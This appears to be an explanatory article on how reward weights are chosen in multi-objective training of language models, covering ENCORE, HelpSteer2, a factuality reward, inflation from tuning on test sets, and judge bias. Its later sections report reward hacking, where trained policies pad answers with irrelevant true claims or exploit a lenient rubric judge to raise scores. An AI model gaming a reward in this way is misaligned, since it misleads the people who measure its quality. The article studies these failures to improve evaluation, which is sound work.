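The researchers tested the weights on the safety tasks of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. One of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, consists of requests that a model should refuse.

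| Weights | Do Not Answer | All five safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 66.4% | 76.4% |
| Random weights | 81.6% | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 79.4% | 85.5% |
| Weights from a trained network | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 91.9% | 88.5% |

ENCORE beat equal weights by 3 points, and most of that gap came from the Do Not Answer task. On the other four tasks, the two were within about 2 points. Equal weights did nearly as well as a network trained to set the weights, which is a reason to include equal weights in any comparison.

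In a second experiment, which started from a different reward model, ENCORE scored 83.1% against 77.7% for equal weights. The ENCORE row of that table seems to contain a mistake. Its five task scores are identical to those that *ENCORE* reports for another experiment, which kept only the five rules with the lowest entropy, but the average given there is 87.3%.

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why high-entropy rules should get little weight. It shows that a rule gains almost no weight in training if it doesn't rate better responses above worse ones. But a high-entropy rule can still rate responses correctly. A rule that gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 is never wrong, yet it has the highest entropy possible with two ratings, because half its ratings are 1 and half are 0. The case for the method therefore rests on the measured correlations,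 which are strong but come from only ten or twenty safety rules at a time.

Statistics alone cannot settle the weights, because someone has to decide what a wide spread of scores means. The inverse-deviation formula gives a component with widely spread scores less weight, to equalize the components' influence. ENCORE usually gives it less weight too, but because it treats spread as a sign of unreliability. Stage-aware dynamic weighting gives it more, on the theory that the model still has something to learn there.

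### Weights from a search on the benchmark

A developer can also try many sets of weights and keep the one that scores best on the benchmark. In *ENCORE*, Li and colleagues write that earlier work on reward models did this with a grid search, and that the method risks data leakage, where information from the test questions gets into the model. They cite two papers, including *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Nvidia dataset of about 21,000 responses that people rated on five attributes.

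The reward models trained on this dataset predict all five ratings. To get a single score for RewardBench, the researchers multiplied the ratings by these weights:

| Attribute | 70-billion-parameter model | 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

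In the appendix on evaluation, Wang and colleagues write that the weights are "based on a search for optimal weights", but they don't name the data. In the main text, they give a shorter formula with weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.80 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, which they found gave the "best differentiation between chosen and rejected responses in RewardBench prompts". These are the first three weights of the smaller model, so RewardBench informed at least those three. They don't say what data they used for the other two weights or for the larger model, and they don't call the search a grid search.

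The charge of leakage is thus well founded only for the two models' RewardBench scores, 88.8% for the smaller model and 92.0% for the larger. The larger model's score put it at the top of the leaderboard in June 2024. It is unclear how much the search raised these scores, but the researchers fitted only five numbers on a benchmark of 2,985 items, so there was less room to overfit than with a small benchmark or a large number of weights.

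Wang and colleagues then used the shorter formula to train language models, and here the objection mostly falls away. They reported those models' results on four other benchmarks, so for this purpose RewardBench served as a validation set. (One of the four, MT Bench, also helped them decide which saved version of a model to keep.)

The weights are hard to interpret as priorities. The search gave helpfulness more than twice as much weight in one model as in the other, although both were trained on the same ratings. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the dataset, so a search can probably shift weight between them with little effect on the score, and small quirks in the benchmark could determine the final weights.

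Weights that rank existing responses well may also work poorly in training. Correctness had the largest weight in the shorter formula. But when Wang and colleagues used that formula to train a model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses. With the same formula and a different training method, the score stayed at 0.63. ENCORE's tests measure only ranking, so they don't show how well its weights work in training.

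### A reward for factual answers

Chen and colleagues printed the results of every weighting they compared, so their work on factual answers shows what choosing weights is like in practice. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. They first had it imitate the most precise of its own responses, and then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

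As before, F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. J is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0. A response in the wrong format gets −1 regardless of its content.

Each term is included to prevent a problem that occurred, or could have occurred, without it. Chen and colleagues trained a model on pairs of responses in which the more precise one counted as better. Removing false statements shortens an answer, so the better response was often the shorter one, and the model learned to write much less. They solved this by keeping only pairs of similar length. In reinforcement learning, the term with λ is meant to prevent the same problem by rewarding supported claims instead. Because the term is logarithmic, the tenth supported claim adds more to the reward than the hundredth.

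Rewarding detail encourages padding, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, and the judge is supposed to catch such answers. During training, the judge is the starting model, which first writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better. The researchers used a stronger judge, GPT-4o, for the reported win rates.

The 1 in F/(T + 1) prevents division by zero when a response makes no claims. It also rewards detail, so a single safe fact no longer earns as much as a long answer without errors. One correct claim out of one earns 0.50, ten out of ten earn 0.91, and fifty out of fifty earn 0.98.

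The effect is large for short answers such as those about the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. With λ = 0, the one-claim answer gets 1/2 = 0.50, the long answer with two errors gets 5/8 = 0.63, and the answer about other bridges gets 6/7 = 0.86. The long answer now beats the short one even without the judge. If it also wins the judge's vote at μ = 0.1, it gets 0.73, still less than the score of the answer about other bridges. The long answer would need a μ above 0.23 to rank first.

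### Exchange rates in the reward

Precision has a weight of 1, so the natural unit for the other terms is a point of precision. Chen and colleagues tried 0, 0.01 and 0.1 for λ, and 0 and 0.1 for μ.

At μ = 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds as much reward as 10 percentage points of precision. A drop in precision from 80% to 71% therefore still increases the reward if it turns a loss into a win.

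The detail term is worth much less. Going from 30 to 40 supported claims adds log(41/31) = 0.28 to the logarithm, which is worth about 0.3 points of precision at λ = 0.01 and about 2.8 points at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.01, the detail term has less effect here than the 1 in the denominator of F/(T + 1). If precision stays at 70%, the same increase in supported claims raises F/(T + 1) by about 0.4 points.

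At λ = 0.1, winning the vote raises the reward as much as multiplying the number of supported claims by about 2.7. At λ = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000, so no realistic amount of detail could make up for losing the vote.

None of this means that padding pays only through the detail term. Take an answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, and add 20 true statements that have little to do with the question. The precision term rises from 30/41 to 50/61, a gain of 8.8 points. The detail term adds 0.5 points at λ = 0.01 and 5.0 at λ = 0.1. Suppose the padding also turns a certain win with the judge into a certain loss:

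| λ | μ | Gain from precision and detail | Loss from the judge | Net effect of padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 0 | +8.8 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | +9.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 10 | −1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 10 | −0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 13.8 | 10 | +3.8 |

With other numbers, the sign would change at a different λ. But the example shows why rewarding precision alone can produce irrelevant answers. True statements are easy to find if they don't have to be about the question, and each one added lowers the proportion of statements that are false.

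### Results of the five weightings

Chen and colleagues trained a model with each of the five weightings. The first row is the starting model, and the win rates are against it.

| λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
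| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision alone, answers in this setup did not lose the detail that the detail term was meant to protect, perhaps because the denominator already rewarded longer answers. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although total claims fell from about 46 to 40. The problem was relevance, and the win rate dropped to 43.5%.

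Adding a small detail term improved both precision and detail but made the win rate much worse. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. This is consistent with the detail term rewarding padding, but a bonus of 0.3 points for ten more claims seems too small to explain a rise from 30.0 to 38.3. The table has one figure per setting and no range, so part of the difference could be variation between training runs.

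Adding the judge's verdict to the reward raised the win rate to 54.4%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points and the number of supported claims by one. Adding the small detail term as well gave 13% more supported claims, 1 point less precision and a win rate of 51.8%. With the larger detail term, the model made 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

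The weights were a poor predictor of which model would do best. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, the reward is precision plus a tenth of the win rate. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is 73.5 for the model trained on it and 78.2 for the model trained without the judge and with λ = 0.01. This comparison is rough, because training used different prompts and a weaker judge. But to reverse the order, the judge-trained model's win rate would have had to be more than 64 percentage points higher than the other model's under the training judge, and it was only 17.5 points higher under GPT-4o. More likely, training with the judge stopped well short of the highest reward available.

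### How the researchers chose their main model

The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no detail term, although the paper's abstract presents a reward for precision, detail and relevance together. The paper's headline results come from this model, which gained 23.1 points in precision and made 23% more supported claims with no loss of helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues averaged the table of weightings over the same six benchmarks as the headline results, and the main model's row contains the headline numbers. They mention no separate data for choosing λ and μ. The 3,000 generated prompts not used for reinforcement learning went into the imitation stage, which left none for validation. The benchmark scores are the only evidence they give for preferring some weightings to others, so this counts as selection on the test set by the definitions of the holdout method.

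They report the scores for every weighting, call both λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 reasonable when μ = 0.1, and state that the main conclusions hold for either. The table supports this. With λ = 0.01, the gain in precision would have been 22.1 points and the win rate 51.8%. The increase in supported claims would have been 40% instead of 23%, so selecting for the largest gain in detail would have favored the λ = 0.01 model.

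Chen and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, with the same headline numbers in the abstract. A revised version from July 2026 keeps the original weights and scores and does not add a validation set. It does add reasons for using different judges in training and evaluation. In a new limitations section, Chen and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human checks and the risk of training a model to suit one claim checker.

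The choice between models also implies a different exchange rate from the one in the reward. The model trained with λ = 0.01 and no judge was 6.4 points more precise than the main model and made nine more supported claims per answer. Chen and colleagues rejected it because its win rate was 17.5 points lower. A point of win rate was therefore worth at least 0.37 points of precision to them, compared with 0.1 in the reward. They had good grounds, since they considered that model's precision inflated by irrelevant facts, but they still made the final trade-off by reading the benchmark table. The two weightings they call reasonable are the only ones with a win rate above 50%, so they seem, in effect, to have applied a threshold.

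All five weightings raised precision by at least 22 points and increased the number of supported claims, so those gains didn't come just from picking a favorable weighting. But the win rate for helpfulness ranged from 36.9% to 54.4%, so whether training made the model less helpful depends on the weights.

The main model's results on the separate benchmarks show how narrow that margin is. In each pair of numbers, the first belongs to the starting model:

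| Benchmark | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |

Precision rose by at least 19 points on all six benchmarks. The win rate averaged 54.4%, but only 50.4% without LongFact and Biography. LongFact may have been a favorable test, because the researchers had used questions from another part of that dataset as examples when they generated the training prompts. Detail barely increased on LongFact and FAVA but more than doubled on Factory-Hard. A plain average weights the six benchmarks equally, and another value of λ might have looked best with a different mix of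 questions.

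## How much a score rises when weights are chosen on the test set

Every benchmark score contains some luck, because a model may happen to do better on the benchmark's questions than on similar ones. A developer who trains several models with different reward weights and keeps the one with the best score is selecting partly for luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so the chosen model's score is too high on average. The average excess is the selection inflation.

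### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a developer tries N sets of weights and all N models are equally good, with a true score of m. Each measured score is m plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If there are two models, with scores a and b, the higher score is

max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term averages m. The second can't be negative, and it averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. That is the selection inflation for two models. For N models it is

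selection inflation = κ · σ

where κ is the average of the highest of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Settings tried (N) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 3,125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 3.55 |

When σ is 1.5 points, the best of five scores is too high by 1.7 points on average, and the best of thirty by 3.1 points.

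In practice the errors are not independent, because all the models answer the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, every score rises, which doesn't help any one model to win. Only the part of the error that is a model's own can do that. If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, that part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and the formula becomes

selection inflation = κ · σ · √(1 − ρ)

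A correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation by 29%, and one of 0.9 reduces it by 68%.

Real differences between the models reduce it further, since a model that is clearly better usually wins on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work this out for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. Write e for σ√(1 − ρ), and let the true scores have a standard deviation of s. The inflation is then

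κ · e² / √(s² + e²)

If s equals e, this is 71% of the value for equally good models. If s is three times e, it is 32%.

These reductions can be large. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score on public leaderboards is inflated. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark. They then rescaled this excess to the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks, and the two leaders had solved 79.2%. If all 173 models had been equally good, with independent errors, the top score would have been about 4.9 points too high, but the estimated inflation was 0.9 points.

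The estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks and was highest on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Because σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

An inflation of 0.9 points can still matter if the claimed improvements are similarly small. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and Xu and colleagues note that seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

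### How fast a grid of weights grows

The exchange rates between objectives depend only on the ratios of the weights, so a developer can fix one weight at 1 and vary the others. With five levels for each free weight, there are 5² = 25 settings for three objectives, 5³ = 125 for four and 5⁵ = 3,125 for six.

The inflation grows much more slowly than the number of settings in the grid. Going from 25 settings to 3,125, a factor of 125, raises κ only from 1.97 to 3.55. Neighboring settings on a fine grid also tend to produce similar models with similar errors, so the effective number of settings is smaller than the number tried.

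Nobody is likely to train 3,125 language models to choose six weights, but trying that many settings takes almost no compute when the weights only combine existing ratings, as they did for the HelpSteer2 reward models. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so at an accuracy of 90%, σ is about 0.55 points if every item counts equally. Even picking the highest score from 3,125 equally good settings with independent errors would then inflate the score by about 2 points. The weight search therefore probably added less than that to those models' RewardBench scores.

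### Selection inflation in the factuality case

The two weightings that Chen and colleagues recommended, out of five, had win rates of 54.4% and 51.8%. Judging whether this 2.6-point gap could be luck requires the standard error, the typical error that comes from testing on these particular questions. For a win rate p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Five of the six benchmarks have 250, 141, 241, 183 and 532 questions. The sixth, Factory-Hard, has 421, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FACTORY*. The reported figure is a plain average over the six, and p is near 0.5, so its standard error is

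(1/6) · √(0.25/250 + 0.25/141 + 0.25/241 + 0.25/183 + 0.25/421 + 0.25/532) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. This treats each verdict as a simple win or loss.

The gap between two such averages has a standard error of 1.9 points if their errors are independent and 1.3 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A gap of 2.6 points is therefore 1.4 to 2 standard errors, which is weak evidence that one weighting is more helpful than the other.

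The inflation from selection is smaller than the gap. If all five models were equally good and their errors were independent, it would be 1.16 × 1.3, or about 1.5 points. But three of the weightings had win rates of 45.7% or less, so they had almost no chance of scoring highest by luck. With only two models that could plausibly have come first, the inflation is at most about 0.7 points, or about 0.5 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Subtracting 0.7 points from the main model's 54.4% leaves 53.7%, which is still nearly three standard errors above 50%. Luck in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the model's lead over its starting point.

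These estimates leave out variation between training runs. Two runs with the same weights produce different models because the responses that the policy learns from are sampled at random. When Wang and colleagues trained reasoning models with saturation-aware weights and with SAW, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If win rates vary as much, the gap between the two recommended weightings would have a standard error of about 3 points, so they could easily differ by 2.6 points with no real difference between them. Choosing the higher-scoring of two weightings would then inflate its score by about 1.2 points instead of 0.5. Testing both models on the same questions wouldn't reduce the error from training, because the random variation in one run is independent of that in the other.

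Unlike luck with the test questions, luck in training produces a model that really is better. A company that releases that very model keeps the benefit, but anyone who trains a new model with the same reward weights should expect a lower score. Luck in training therefore inflates the estimate of how good the weights are more than the estimate of how good the model is.

### The argument that the harm is small

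Textbooks treat tuning on the test set as a serious error, but there is a reasonable argument that it does little damage. It has three premises:

- Weights are few. A network with billions of parameters can memorize the answers to a test, but two or three reward weights can't store them.
- Developers try few settings, and κ is only about 2 even for thirty.
- The models answer the same questions, so much of their error is shared and can't affect which one wins.

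If all this is true, the inflation should be small and about the same for every method, so the methods would still be ranked correctly even if all the scores were somewhat too high.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the argument directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. The problem they studied occurs in practice. For example, the developers of RoBERTa, a widely used language model, kept the version with the best score on a validation set and reported results on that same set.

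The researchers tested eight model designs on each of five classification benchmarks, two with images or simple signals and three with text. For each design on each benchmark, they ran 30 searches, each with a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets. In each search they trained 30 models, drawing settings such as the learning rate, the amount of training and the starting point at random for each model. They trained 7,200 models per benchmark (8 × 30 × 30) and 36,000 in all.

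They scored every model on both the validation set and the test set, picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two winners on the test set. The two sets were the same size and drawn in the same way, so the winners should be equally good on average. The gap between their test scores therefore estimates the selection inflation.

The last column gives the formula's prediction for thirty equally good settings with independent errors, calculated from the test set's size and the average accuracy. All gaps are in percentage points.

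| Benchmark | Test examples | Average gap | Range over eight designs | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 11,040 | 0.1 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.5 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | 736 | 1.1 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 |
| RTE (logical implication) | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 |

The measured inflation was between a quarter and a half of the formula's value. This supports the premise about shared errors, though real differences between the settings must also have contributed. On CIFAR-10, the two ways of choosing gave the same score in nearly half the searches, almost always because they had picked the same model.

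For 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the gap was also smaller than the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across searches, so it is easy to miss in a single experiment. But it is a bias, so repeating the experiment doesn't average it out as it would random noise.

The rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set. When scores were averaged over all searches, only 2 of the 40 models overtook another, and in both cases the gap was far smaller than the variation between searches. The best design stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

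The researchers also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 photographs, to check whether the extra points held up on other images. The models chosen by validation score got 86.16% and those chosen by test score got 86.12%, so the advantage had disappeared.

### Replications of older benchmarks

Earlier work on image recognition had suggested the same thing. For years, researchers had used the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and many had tuned their models while looking at the test scores. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and scored existing models on them.

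As Fregonara and colleagues summarize the results, accuracy dropped by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test set. Most of the drop came from a difference in the kind of pictures rather than from overfitting through repeated use of the old test sets. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new sets, and their new scores were close to a linear function of their old ones.

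These replications cover a much longer and less orderly history of test-set reuse than any single experiment could, so they are strong evidence about rankings. The scores themselves held up less well. ImageNet accuracy overestimated accuracy on newly collected photographs by more than 10 points, though overfitting wasn't the main reason.

### When developers tune only one side

The reassuring result about rankings depends on researchers tuning every method on the test set. In papers on multi-objective training, they often compare a new method whose weights they tuned with a baseline they did not tune in the same way. Sometimes the baseline has nothing to tune, such as the starting model in the factuality case, which has no reward weights.

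Fregonara and colleagues also compared each model's test-tuned score with its competitors' validation-tuned scores. This time, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one competitor, up from 2 before. On three of the five benchmarks, the second-best design would have taken first place. Inflation of about a point is enough to change the order when the leading methods have similar scores.

One-sided selection has also happened on a large scale outside the laboratory. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

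If 27 versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score is too high by about 2σ. A competitor who submits one version gets no such increase. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome, but that interest doesn't affect the arithmetic.

Their other main finding was that a model's win rate on a test built from prompts similar to Arena's rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when they raised the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. No plausible amount of selection among equally good models would produce a gain of 26 points on a test of reasonable size. Choosing weights on a benchmark overfits to it much less than training on similar data does.

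One-sided tuning can also affect the decision whether to tune. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned the prompts of eleven open-weight models for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They compared the usual practice of reporting the winning prompt's score with selecting a prompt on some questions and evaluating it on others. In some cases, the choice of procedure changed the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt was better than the default. The same could happen with reward weights if a tuned weighting is only slightly better than equal weights.

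### When developers search adaptively

Fregonara and colleagues drew their thirty settings at random. Developers usually choose the next reward weights after seeing the last score. If a higher weight on helpfulness seemed to work, they raise it again, even if the improvement was luck. The researchers list their random sampling as a limitation, since an adaptive search could produce a larger gap.

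Hu and Tang tested adaptive search on prompts instead of reward weights. A language model wrote four new versions of an instruction, kept the best one if it beat the current version, and repeated this for up to 20 rounds, using the same test items each time. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 other items.

The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the other items when 16 items were used for selection, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256, depending on the task and model. The search produced 80 candidates, in twenty rounds of four versions. For 80 equally good, independent candidates with an accuracy of 70%, the formula gives about 28 points for 16 items and 7 points for 256. So the search did not inflate scores more than independent draws could have, even though it used feedback.

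It could still suggest progress where there was none. In one experiment, Hu and Tang started from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 items, the loops' reported gains averaged 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on the other. Accuracy on the other items fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

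The six factuality benchmarks have 1,768 questions in total, so a search for reward weights on them is closer to the larger setting. Each new set of weights also requires a training run, which makes 80 attempts unlikely. But developers tune other settings at the same time, so the number of attempts can be larger than the table of weights shows. Trying every combination of the values that Lu and colleagues list for their second method would take 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 attempts. If test scores influenced the choice of any of those values, the values tried count towards N as much as the reward weights do.

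### When luck in training affects the choice

The premise about shared errors is weakest in reinforcement learning, where separate runs can end very differently. A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) searched for good settings on some seeds and then trained with those settings on new seeds.

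Some results were much worse on new seeds than on the seeds used to choose the settings. On Acrobot, a simulated two-joint arm that has to swing itself up, an automated search that tried each setting on one seed found settings with an average score of 71, where lower is better. The same settings averaged 341 on new seeds. Trying each setting on three seeds did not help this search, whose result went from 76 to 381. The result of plain random search with three seeds worsened much less, from 88 to 99.

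A difference of that size could easily reverse a comparison. Eimer and colleagues warn against reporting a new method's score on the seeds used to tune it and a baseline's score on new seeds, which again gives only one method the benefit of selection. They also found that papers rarely report their tuning seeds, so readers can't tell whether this has happened.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two tasks and then compared algorithms on six. The conclusions varied a lot when the experiments used 100 seeds to choose the settings, and even more when they used three.

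The figures from these small control problems shouldn't be carried over to language models. A network learning to swing an arm starts untrained and may never find a solution. A language model in reinforcement learning can already do much of the task, so complete failures should be rarer. Even so, run-to-run differences of 2 points are larger than the 1.3-point standard error from the questions in the factuality case, and adding test questions would reduce only that standard error.

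### When the claim is about a trade-off

A correct ranking is enough for a reader who only wants to know which method is best. But papers on several objectives often also report amounts, such as how much precision a model gained and how much helpfulness it lost. For those claims, an upward shift in every score is an error even if the ranking stays the same.

Selection can inflate several objectives at once. Suppose a developer chooses among ten equally good models by adding precision and win rate, both in percentage points, and each has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The sum has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, so the winner's sum is too high by 1.54 × 1.41σ, or 2.18σ. Half of this excess falls on each objective, so the chosen model looks about 1.09σ better than it is on both measures, and the trade-off between them looks smaller than it is.

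If the developer chooses weights by win rate alone, the win rate is inflated, but precision stays unbiased as long as the errors in the two scores are unrelated. To tell which numbers to distrust, readers therefore need to know which score the developer used to choose the weights.

A small inflation in a score matters most when the score is near a threshold. The claim that training did not make a model less helpful rests on a win rate of at least 50%. A model with a true win rate of 49% and a standard error of 1.3 points has a 22% chance of scoring above 50%. If a developer trains five such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores above 50% is 72%. The chance is lower if the errors are correlated, but the developer could still report a model as no less helpful when all five had become slightly less helpful.

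In the factuality case, this risk applies more to the weighting with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, at 51.8%, than to the main model, at 54.4%. Inflation of a point or two would make little difference to the gains in precision, which were more than ten times as large.

The best estimates of the inflation still come from classifiers. Fregonara and colleagues trained no model by reinforcement learning, and a label is easier to score than a long answer. Repeating their design for reward weights would take a lot of compute, because it requires 30 × 30 = 900 training runs for one model on one benchmark. Chen and colleagues used 40 high-end Nvidia chips for a single reinforcement learning run, and another 32 to check the claims.

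## Failures that fresh test questions do not reveal

Testing the chosen model on new questions removes selection inflation but does not reveal some other faults. The reward and the evaluation may rely on the same flawed measure, the evaluation may leave out something that matters, or the reward may work well only with the model and algorithm used to choose it.

### When the reward and the evaluation share a measure

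*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's bias is the part of its score that systematically rewards something other than quality, such as length or flattery. Adding new questions averages out the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Training increases the bias, because a point gained through bias earns the policy as much reward as a point gained through quality and is often easier to get. If the evaluation has the same bias as the reward, this increase looks like an improvement in quality.

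Chen and colleagues used the claim checker VeriScore both to train their factuality model and to report its precision, but with different language models for each. In training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracted and checked the claims. For the reported scores, they used the two models fine-tuned for these tasks in the original VeriScore.

This separation protects against the quirks of a particular model. If Llama tended to accept any claim with an exact date, the policy might learn to add dates, but a different checker could still reject the false ones. The separation doesn't help with flaws that the two versions share. Both search Google for evidence, so both may accept a false claim that many websites repeat. Both also count supported claims that have little to do with the question. So if VeriScore had been the only measure, the model trained with a small detail term and no judge would have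 looked successful on any number of new questions, despite its win rate of 36.9%.

### How training finds a judge's errors

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how a judge model's errors grow during training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

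Every 25 steps, the researchers scored the model on 300 test questions per subject that it had not trained on. They picked out the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and had three stronger models from different companies check them. The table shows the share, by weight, that all three rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
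| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had judged the untrained model's medical responses much more accurately. It agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of criteria, and only about 10% of its verdicts gave credit wrongly. A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on responses from a policy trained to score well with it. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when a response met only one of two requirements or merely touched on the right topic.

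On the test questions, the scores given by GPT-4o-mini kept rising until about the end of training, while those given by stronger models leveled off. Testing on new questions with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge would not have revealed this difference.

Switching to a different benchmark doesn't reveal overfitting to the judge if the same judge does the scoring. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score from the training judge climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in leniency between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose.

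The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion counts toward the reward every time. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points on the medical benchmark and 7 on the science benchmark. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model still fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

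The judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded the same responses, with the same rubric weights, after being told not to reward responses merely for claiming to be correct.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the better training judge, with its starting point. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated both models on a scale from 1 to 7:

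| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The rubric weights may explain this. Criteria for including something in the response carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, and lowered the share of correctness and omission criteria that it met from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the gain added about 13.4 points of reward and the loss subtracted about 0.2.

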